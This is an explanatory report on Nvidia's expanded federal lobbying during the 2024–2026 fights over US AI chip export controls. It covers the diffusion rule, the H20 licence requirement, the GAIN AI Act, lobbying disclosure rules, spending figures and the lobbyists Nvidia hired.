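# Nvidia's expansion of federal lobbying during the 2024–2025 fights over chip export controls

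## Which export rules did Nvidia oppose, and what must US lobbyists disclose?

Nvidia designs the processors that most AI developers use to train and run their models. It reported spending about $5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven to eight times its 2024 figure. Much of that lobbying opposed US export controls, the rules that forbid sending certain goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. Nvidia opposed the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, and a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. It also opposed bills such as the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers to serve US buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

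Most public evidence about this lobbying comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). Understanding them requires knowing what the chip rules did and what lobbyists must report.

### Chip controls before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022. BIS recounted its reasoning in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal name of the diffusion rule. It had concluded that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services would use advanced AI to plan and decide faster, run autonomous weapons, and process radar and intercepted signals. It also feared that China would use the chips to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to watch its own citizens. The 2022 rule therefore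 required a licence to send certain chips to China, and covered some of the machines that make such chips.

A year later BIS changed the technical tests and added more countries. It also began requiring licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

The tests use two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, which lets the tests cover small chips that a buyer could combine. The strictest controls apply to a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a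 TPP just under 2,400 and a density below 3.2 falls outside both tiers.

Each time the US tightened its export rules, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best processors with slower links. The 2023 rules dropped the link-speed test and covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with less processing power to fit under the new thresholds. US rules have kept Nvidia's leading AI processors out of China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025), and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long criticised the rules.

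### The AI diffusion rule

Until January 2025, the controls covered only particular destinations and buyers, which left out most of the world. The diffusion rule instead required a licence to send a top-tier chip to any country, with exemptions for cases that BIS thought safe. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It also wanted the very large clusters that train the most advanced models to be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. A separate part of the rule controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

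The licensing rules depended on the chips' destination. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips without a licence if their parent companies were also based in this group or the United States. They had to certify that they would not transfer the chips to companies outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS kept its existing rules for Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and continued to presume that it would deny a licence.

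Every other country, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil, fell in between and faced quantity limits. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, equates the basic country cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The other chip counts below use the same ratio.

| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit applies to | Limit in TPP | Approximate high-end chips |
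|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | One buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Licence, after the country's government gives security assurances | A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

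BIS would presume approval of licences up to the country cap and refuse those above it. A validated end user is a data centre operator that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS set the allocations for national validated end users about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allied places could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in many countries under one approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A further exception covered the supply chain by letting private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them.

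The 50,000-chip figure overstates how tight the rule was. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), shipments to validated users did not count against a country's cap, so a country with several approved operators could have imported far more. But approval required an intensive application and brought continuing security duties. Sales to Poland or Switzerland that had needed no permission would have depended on a quota, a certificate or a vetting process in Washington.

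The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and until January 2026 for some security measures. BIS also took public comments until May 15. That left the incoming Trump administration four months to change course, and BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

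### The H20 licence requirement

The restriction that cost Nvidia money was a separate licence requirement for exporting the H20 to China. The US government told the company about it directly on April 9, 2025, and left the published thresholds, which the H20 had met, unchanged.

A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but Nvidia expected to lose sales because of this one. In its results for the quarter that ended on April 27, NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. It had designed the chip primarily for the Chinese market, so it could not easily sell the stock to other customers. The charge does not include lost sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the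 following quarter.

Nvidia remained very profitable, with revenue of $44.1 billion for the quarter. Its gross margin, adjusted for items such as stock-based pay, was 61 percent and would have been 71.3 percent without the charge. The charge was about 900 times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in all of 2025.

### Who must register, and on what forms

The LDA covers fewer people than the everyday word "lobbyist" suggests. Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the official manual for filers, a person is a lobbyist for a client only if they are paid for the work, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period.

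A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a "covered official" on behalf of a client, about legislation, regulation or similar matters. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees in the departments. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered. A company can therefore discuss its chips with career licensing staff at BIS without making a lobbying contact. The Act also exempts communications that a government licence requires.

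Registration also depends on money thresholds, in addition to these tests. A company that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying expenses exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. An outside firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. These thresholds rose from $14,000 and $3,000 on January 1, 2025, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The increase is too small to affect Nvidia.

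Filers must register within 45 days on Form LD-1. They name the client, the lobbyists and the issues they expect to work on, and list any covered official positions the lobbyists held in the previous twenty years. The form has no field for the fee. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Nvidia, effective August 5, 2025, is typical. It lists a former chief counsel to Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist among the lobbyists and describes the work only as semiconductor trade and artificial intelligence issues.

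Form LD-2, the quarterly report due 20 days after the quarter ends, covers lobbying income and expenses. An outside firm files one for each client and reports its income from that client. A company with in-house lobbyists files a single report of its lobbying expenses. A company without in-house lobbyists doesn't file, so the only record of its lobbying is its outside firms' reports.

Filers also name the active lobbyists and describe the specific issues they lobbied on, including any bill numbers. From a list, filers select the houses of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted.

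### What the dollar figures include

A filer with less than $5,000 of lobbying income or expenses in a quarter ticks a box instead of reporting an amount. Above that, it gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a fee of $5,700 becomes $10,000. Rounding changes a quarterly figure by at most $5,000 and a year's total by at most $20,000, which is negligible for a company that reports more than a million dollars a quarter but large for a firm on a small retainer. The estimates themselves are a bigger source of error, because the Act sets no special record-keeping rules and a company may average its staff's estimates of their time or count the whole budget of its Washington office.

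Adding a company's lobbying total to its outside firms' income usually counts the same money twice. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require a company with in-house lobbyists to include all payments to outside lobbying firms in its own expenses, even though those firms also file reports. The company must also include the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying. In one of their examples, an association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000, so its expenses are $17,000. Adding the firm's $7,000 to that figure would give $24,000 and count the payment twice.

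Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use when they total their spending. Method A uses the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which covers efforts to influence Congress and covered federal officials, including research and preparation. It excludes state lobbying and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. If a company pays one firm to write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements asking citizens to call Congress, only the fee for the plan counts.

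Method C uses the definition of lobbying in section 162(e) of the tax code, which businesses use to work out the lobbying costs they may not deduct. This definition includes state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, and the company may not subtract them. However, it covers fewer executive branch officials, so some of a company's conversations with department officials may not count. The same activity can therefore produce a higher or lower total under Method C, depending on where the company spent its money. Method B is for charities. A company that picks a tax-code method must use it for the whole calendar year.

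Nvidia marked Method C, which uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, on its report for the first quarter of 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Its reported spending is therefore not exactly comparable with that of a company using Method A. Subtracting outside firms' fees from Nvidia's total also gives only an inexact figure for its in-house spending, because lobbying firms cannot choose the tax definition and may count their income on a different basis.

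### What the reports leave out

In that 2026 report, Nvidia gave a single figure, $1.29 million, for lobbying in five issue areas: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, computers, and defence. Under trade it named the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, along with the annual defence bill and the export regulations. It said its lobbyists had contacted the Senate, the House, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House bodies. It did not break down the spending by bill, or between Congress and the executive branch. Nvidia also did not have to state what its lobbyists said or whether they supported or opposed any of the bills, so readers have to get the company's position from its public statements or from news reporting.

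Outside firms can disclose even less. For the last quarter of 2025, BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from Nvidia and described the work in one sentence about semiconductor trade and AI, with no bill number. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House consider even a bill number alone inadequate, because the public should be able to learn the specific issue from the report itself. BGR's description falls short of that standard if the firm lobbied on a particular bill, but the filing doesn't show whether it did. If BGR worked only on general policy, it had no bill number to give. The Secretary and the Clerk can query a report, but the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

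Chief executives can stay out of the filings almost entirely. The official guidance gives the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to press an official about a contract. The company must count his plane ticket and a share of his salary in its lobbying expenses, but it does not name him, because he spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying. The report's list of agencies contacted also covers only contacts by lobbyists. If Huang meets the president to argue for chip sales, the meeting may appear in Nvidia's report only as a few thousand dollars added to the quarterly total.

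## How much did Nvidia spend, and whom did it hire?

Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Pritchard's *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026) and the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The quarterly figures for 2024 are outside firms' fees, while those from 2025 onward come from Nvidia's own reports.

| Period | Amount | What it counts |
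|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | $160,000 | Fees of two outside firms |
| All of 2024 | About $640,000 | The same fees over four quarters (estimate) |
| First quarter 2025 | $940,000 | Nvidia's own report, later amended |
| Second quarter 2025 | $620,000 | Nvidia's own report |
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.9 million | Nvidia's own report, later amended |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $1.44 million, then $1.46 million | Nvidia's own report, before and after a second filing |
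| All of 2025 | $4.97 million | Nvidia's own reports |
| First quarter 2026 | $1.29 million | Nvidia's own report |
| Second quarter 2026 | $1.25 million | Nvidia's own report |

The figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 come from Quiver Quantitative, a site that republishes filings. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives the figures for the second and third quarters, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026.

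Nvidia's four original reports for 2025 add up to $4.9 million, $70,000 less than the annual total. Amendments probably explain the gap. A second filing for the fourth quarter, which Quiver Quantitative recorded in spring 2026, added $20,000. Congress.wiki, another tracker, lists amended reports for the first and third quarters, and increases totaling $50,000 in those reports would account for the rest. Rounding of the third quarter's $1.9 million can't be the cause, because Legis1, a lobbying news service, puts the first three quarters at $3.46 million, which equals the sum of the figures in the table.

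### How much of the increase was new spending

Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. That rate comes to $640,000 a year, and the 2025 total is 7.8 times as much, consistent with the "eightfold" rise that Raw Story reported. Some accounts may put the growth at seven times because they count only the increase, which was 6.8 times the $640,000.

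All of these multiples compare unlike things, because the 2024 figure leaves out Nvidia's own staff, office costs and trade association dues.

Nvidia registered as an employer of lobbyists effective March 31, 2025, and seems to have reported little or no in-house lobbying before then. Congress.wiki's list of the company's own filings starts with that registration. Legis1 counted $5.31 million in 44 disclosures between 2015 and the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting the $3.46 million that Nvidia reported itself leaves $1.85 million for the decade, or about $45,000 a filing, as one would expect from outside firms on retainer.

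Nvidia had government affairs staff, and therefore some in-house costs, before any filing included those costs. The Hill reported that it hired a director of government affairs from Airbnb while Xavier Becerra was health secretary (2021 to January 2025). The hire doesn't show that Nvidia should have registered sooner, because someone with that title may spend too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist under the LDA.

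The first report on the new basis gives a rough upper limit for those costs. If Nvidia had spent $940,000 in every quarter of 2024 without having to report most of it, its real total for that year would have been $3.76 million, and spending would have grown by only a third in 2025. If it did no in-house lobbying in 2024, spending rose nearly eightfold. The actual increase was somewhere between the two, and probably more than a third, since Nvidia was fighting the diffusion rule in the first quarter of 2025 and listed that rule by its official number in its report.

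The rise within 2025 is much firmer evidence, because every figure comes from the same company on the same form. Nvidia's spending tripled between the second and third quarters, while other large technology companies did not increase theirs at the same pace. Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* put the spending of eight companies, including Nvidia, at $36 million for the first half of 2025. Issue One, the campaign group behind that count, later put the full year at $71 million in *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*, so the eight spent about $35 million in the second half. Nvidia's share rose from roughly 4 percent in the first half to nearly 10 percent in the second.

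The subjects Nvidia said it lobbied on also changed. By the fourth quarter it was naming bills: the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips, and the annual defence bill, including one Senate amendment to it.

### The outside firms

Nvidia hired at least two lobbying firms in August 2025. Their fees were small compared with Nvidia's own lobbying total, and both firms reported contacting only Congress.

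| Team | Start date | Amount reported | Lobbyists' former employers | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel Group | August 5, 2025 | $40,000 (third quarter 2025) | White House, US Trade Representative, Energy Department, Senate majority leader, a House member | House, Senate |
| BGR | August 14, 2025 | $120,000 (fourth quarter 2025) | White House, National Security Council, several senators and House members | House, Senate |
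| Nvidia's own staff | March 31, 2025 | $1.29 million (first quarter 2026) | White House, Treasury, US Trade Representative, Homeland Security, Federal Communications Commission, Congress | House, Senate, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, Defense, three White House bodies |

The BGR Government Affairs team had the closer links to the defence bill. Two of its five lobbyists, Erskine Wells and Joseph Lai, used to work for Senator Roger Wicker, who in 2025 chaired the committee that writes the Senate's version. Lai and a third lobbyist, Dan Greenwood, had handled relations with Congress for the White House, and Greenwood had also done so for the National Security Council. The other two had worked for members of Congress.

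Nvidia's lobbyists at the Vogel Group included Kathryn Hendrickson, a former deputy chief of staff to the US Trade Representative and former chief of staff of the Energy Department's renewables office, and Stephen Borg, a former chief of staff to a House member. The Vogel Group (2025) had registered to lobby on trade and the computer industry, but its third-quarter report lists only defence as an issue area. The description repeats an entry in Nvidia's own first-quarter report word for word, including "no specific legislation introduced or pending in 2025 Q1". Someone evidently copied the text without updating it. The defence bill was before Congress by the third quarter, and another firm's $80,000 report, republished by Quiver Quantitative, named both chambers' versions. A missing bill number in one of these filings is therefore only weak evidence that nobody lobbied on the bill.

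Trackers name three more firms:

- Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck listed ten lobbyists when it registered for Nvidia, according to Legis1, to work on trade and the computer industry. It is one of Washington's largest lobbying firms for AI companies, and Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* lists Palantir among its other clients.
- The Nickles Group, which the former Republican senator Don Nickles founded, reported $320,000 from Nvidia over four filings, according to Congress.wiki. That averages $80,000 a quarter, the same fee that each of Nvidia's two firms received in early 2024.
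- Tiber Creek also appears in Legis1's account of Nvidia's lobbying firms.

Even if all five firms had charged as much as BGR in the fourth quarter of 2025, their fees would have totaled $600,000, about two-fifths of what Nvidia reported. The rest would have gone to Nvidia's own staff, overheads, dues and anything else its accounting method counts as lobbying.

### Nvidia's own lobbyists

The Washington staff dealt with the executive branch as well as Congress. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA (2026) listed five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had held government posts that the LDA covers:

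- Stewart Barber advised the Republican senator Saxby Chambliss, then worked for the US Trade Representative and the White House during the first Trump administration.
- Zachary Isakowitz worked at the Treasury from 2017 to 2021, partly for the under secretary responsible for terrorism and financial intelligence. He was then legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican who from January 2023 chaired the House committee that oversees export controls.
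- Flynn Rico-Johnson spent about five years with Representative Doris Matsui, a Democrat, and then advised a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025.
- David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security in 2021 and had earlier been a senior lawyer for House Democrats.

Ned Finkle, the fifth, listed no such post. He is the contact on Nvidia's registration and submits its reports.

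The team therefore had two people with Republican backgrounds and two with Democratic ones, and the two Republicans had more direct experience of trade and sanctions policy. The filing lists all five under every issue area, so it doesn't show who handled export controls. Nvidia reported contacting the Energy Department only about energy and the Defense Department only about defence, but it reported contacting the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, about trade, computers and competition.

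An outside team that previously worked for Nvidia contacted the Commerce Department, one of its agencies and the House, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation*. The team included two former aides to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former health department official from the first Trump administration. Nvidia may have brought executive branch work in-house after it registered to lobby, but confirming that would require the 2025 reports from its other three firms.

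Nvidia made its most senior lobbying hire after the 2025 fights. On June 11, 2026, Bruce Andrews announced that he would head the company's government affairs in Washington (Cherney, *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*). He is chief external affairs officer and reports to the general counsel, Tim Teter (Chowdhry, 2026, *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs*). Andrews was deputy commerce secretary, the second-ranking official in the department that runs BIS, from 2014 to 2017. He led government affairs at Intel, a rival chipmaker, from September 2021 to January 2025 (CSIS, *Bruce Andrews*).

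### How Nvidia compares with other companies

Nvidia's lobbying spending remained mid-sized for a technology company. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, and TikTok's parent ByteDance spent $8.3 million, according to Issue One figures cited in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. OpenAI spent just under $3 million, about 70 percent more than in 2024.

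Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, its highest quarterly total and nearly as much as Microsoft's $2 million. Axios reported that Amazon spent $4.4 million and Meta $5.8 million that quarter, and that Anthropic passed $1 million for the first time. The companies that outspent Nvidia also lobby on privacy, content moderation, online safety and other issues, so the gap in spending on chips and AI is smaller than the gap in total spending.

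AMD, which also sells AI processors, raised its lobbying budget in 2025, while Intel and Qualcomm cut theirs substantially, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less on lobbying than in 2024.

By 2026, the AI developers had caught up with Nvidia in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million, and OpenAI's spending was within $50,000 of Nvidia's. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta still led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million.

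*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, up 22 percent from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count many fees twice.

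The sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's sales. In the quarter when it took the H20 charge, the company earned $4.97 million in revenue roughly every fifteen minutes.

### Tim Teter and the Semiconductor Industry Association

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on December 1, 2026, gave a much larger lobbying figure. It reported that Teter had helped run an effort of nearly $10.5 million to persuade federal lawmakers to let the chip industry keep selling technology to China. He had also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board he has long sat on. The association publicly opposed the diffusion rule in January 2025 and urged the Biden administration to leave the matter to its successor.

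The public filings do not add up to the CBS total of $10.5 million for Nvidia. Pritchard matched $4.97 million to the company's own 2025 reports and could not trace $3.7 million. The remaining $1.8 million or so must come from other filings. If Nvidia's outside firms filed them, the total counts those firms' fees twice. If the association filed them, part of the money is Nvidia's dues, probably also counted twice, and the rest came from other chip companies. Covering a longer period would also raise the total, since Nvidia's own reports from January 2025 to June 2026 add up to $7.5 million.

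Nvidia's $4.97 million also covered lobbying on energy, quantum computing, workforce and competition policy, so not all of it was for sales to China. It is still the safer figure for Nvidia's reported lobbying, since $10.5 million is at best an estimate for a wider industry effort.

CBS's account of Teter's role doesn't depend on that sum. Its sources said he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026), a summary of the CBS report, describes him as overseeing the government affairs team from California. NVIDIA's lobbying policy, *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), also suggests he was in charge, since it requires the general counsel's approval for a range of political activities. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying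 push* reports that Teter testified to Congress behind closed doors on December 2, 2026.

Teter is not among the five lobbyists in Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026. He may fall below the LDA's 20 percent threshold even though he called Lutnick frequently. The list is therefore a poor guide to who made Nvidia's case to the administration.

### Trade association dues and other missing amounts

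Investors have asked Nvidia to publish some of the missing figures. In a 2026 shareholder proposal published by the investor coalition ICCR, they objected that Nvidia named four trade associations it supported in 2025 but did not disclose how much of its payments to them went to lobbying. They made the same objection about payments to "social welfare" groups, non-profits that may lobby and take part in politics. Nvidia's quarterly total does not list its dues separately, so a breakdown would show how much of the Semiconductor Industry Association's work Nvidia paid for.

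The proposal also said that the federal total leaves out Nvidia's lobbying of state governments, but that may be wrong. If Nvidia used Method C in 2025, as it did in early 2026, the total includes state lobbying, though readers can't separate it from the federal part. The investors cited Exxon, Procter & Gamble and others as models for fuller disclosure. Those companies send shareholders annual reports on federal and state lobbying, including lobbying through trade associations.

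The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) does not cover some channels of influence. Jensen Huang was chosen for the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that he has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Revolving Door Project argues that the council seat let him lobby Trump personally on AI, but the LDA exempts what members of federal advisory committees say in that role.

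In August 2026 Nvidia also formed a federal political action committee, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026). Such committees collect voluntary donations, mostly from a company's employees, and give them to candidates. They report to the Federal Election Commission, so the money will not appear in Nvidia's lobbying total.

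## What did Nvidia argue, and what did its opponents answer?

### The diffusion rule

Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule on the day the Biden administration announced it. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote on Nvidia's blog that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He argued that the United States led in computing because its government had let companies design and sell mainstream computers as they liked, and that foreign use of American technology brings growth at home. He also wrote that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would cover technology already common in gaming PCs. He praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to its policies. Nvidia had usually left such arguments to trade associations, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls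 on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025).

Nvidia had a lot of business at stake. It earned more abroad than in the United States, and about 17 percent of its revenue came from China, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule too.

The Biden administration answered that controls on exports to China alone did not keep chips out of the country. Goldman points to a 2024 newspaper investigation of an underground network that moved Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore. The administration also wanted more than a modest lead. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough. A government with that aim has reason to care where companies build every large cluster, even in friendly countries.

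Finkle's point about gaming PCs was weak, since the exception for small orders let each buyer import roughly 1,700 high-end chips a year. His point about competitiveness was stronger. Poland, Switzerland and Israel faced caps, and a government that can't count on American supply has a motive to look for another supplier. How much business Nvidia would have lost that way depends largely on how many chips Huawei, its main Chinese rival, could have made. That question was also central to the fight over the H20.

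### The H20

Jensen Huang says he supports export controls in principle. But he told reporters at the Capitol in December 2025 that selling China only weak chips drives its buyers away without slowing Beijing, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. The argument is partly about software. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* puts about half of the world's AI developers in China. Developers write code for the chips they have, so if they move to Huawei's chips, Huawei gains the tools and habits that now tie them to Nvidia. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, similarly held that the US keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

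Opponents answered that the H20 was much better than its processing score suggested, especially for running models that a developer has already trained. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes a second from it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of it to produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, so memory speed limits it to about 57 tokens a second. Processing power would allow about 2,100, since each token takes about 140 billion operations and a chip just under the 2,400 TPP threshold can do nearly 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

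A data centre can use some of the spare processing power by serving many users at once, because each pass through memory then produces a token for every user. Training processes far more tokens per pass, so processing power is usually the limit. The H20 has less than 15 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which scores about 16,000 TPP according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). The 2023 thresholds therefore made the H20 poor for training but left it good for running models.

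The military argument rests on how hard it is to control a chip once it is in China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites analysts at the Center for a New American Security who warned that buyers could redirect chips after delivery. It also notes that the Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely customer, as a "Chinese Military Company". Those warnings concerned the more powerful H200, but they apply to any chip Nvidia ships to China. They show that Washington would struggle to keep the Chinese military from using H20s, but not that the military has used them.

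Recent figures on Chinese output support the opponents' case. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing in December 2025, a speaker pointed out that Huawei's published plans showed its 2026 chip performing worse than its 2025 chip.

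Feith also testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest chip was still behind the H100. This comparison matters less for the H20, because Chinese buyers could not legally get Nvidia's leading chips, and a Huawei chip that is worse than the H100 can still be better than the H20 at training.

If Huawei sells everything it can make, extra demand won't raise its output quickly, and a ban on the H20 leaves China with less computing power for some years. Nvidia is warning about what happens later, once guaranteed customers have paid for Huawei's factories and software. But Beijing seems to want Huawei to have those customers whatever Washington does. After the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in summer 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip. Khawam quotes the vice chairman of China's semiconductor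 association on Nvidia's products: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." If that is the policy, H20 sales would give China computing power in the meantime without making it abandon Huawei. Some analysts think the refusals were a bargaining tactic to get better chips, which also suggests China still needed them.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The GAIN AI Act would have added a condition to export licences. Under the November 2025 version (U.S. Congress, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025), a chipmaker that wanted to sell an advanced data centre chip to a Chinese company would first have had to publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 business days to request the chips. Any American who then took real steps to complete a purchase within another 15 business days would have had priority over the Chinese buyer.

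The chipmaker would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing one in the next twelve months, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence without this certification, which would not guarantee approval.

The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains an earlier version, which Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed as an amendment to the defence bill. The two versions differ in ways that matter for Nvidia's objections.

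| | September 2025 amendment | November 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | Advanced chips to every country outside three listed groups | Advanced data centre chips to companies based in, or with a parent in, China and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Exports that need the certification | To arms-embargoed countries, and countries that host or plan to host their military or intelligence facilities | All of the above |
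| What the seller must reveal | Price and quantity | No prices, customer names or contract terms |
| Backlog | Commerce Department to define | Documented orders the seller can't fill in normal delivery times |
| Chips of 4,800 TPP or more | Non-binding statement that Commerce should deny export licences | No special treatment |
| American cloud companies abroad | No exemption | Approved companies need no licence outside the embargoed countries for chips they own and control |

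Both versions of the bill covered chips with memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second or more. The H20 has nearly three times that, so the bill would have covered it despite its low processing score.

Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition worldwide and compared its effects to those of the diffusion rule, according to Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025). The comparison had some basis in September, when the amendment called for licences in much of the world. Even then, the priority test did not apply to ordinary sales to allies, and Sen. Jim Banks said the bill would not restrict exports to them (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025). By November the comparison was hard to defend, because the bill no longer required new licences outside the embargoed group and removed some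 existing licence requirements for American cloud companies.

### Were American buyers going without?

Banks and Warren's amendment stated that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans waited many months for the latest ones. It said that making chips for embargoed countries used factory capacity that could have served Americans. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concluded that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the US could not use.

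Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". It denied that H20 sales reduced its supply of the H100, the H200 or its newer Blackwell chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* supports Nvidia's position, quoting White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. It also calls the bill protectionist because the bill would hold back chips that security rules otherwise allow Chinese customers to buy.

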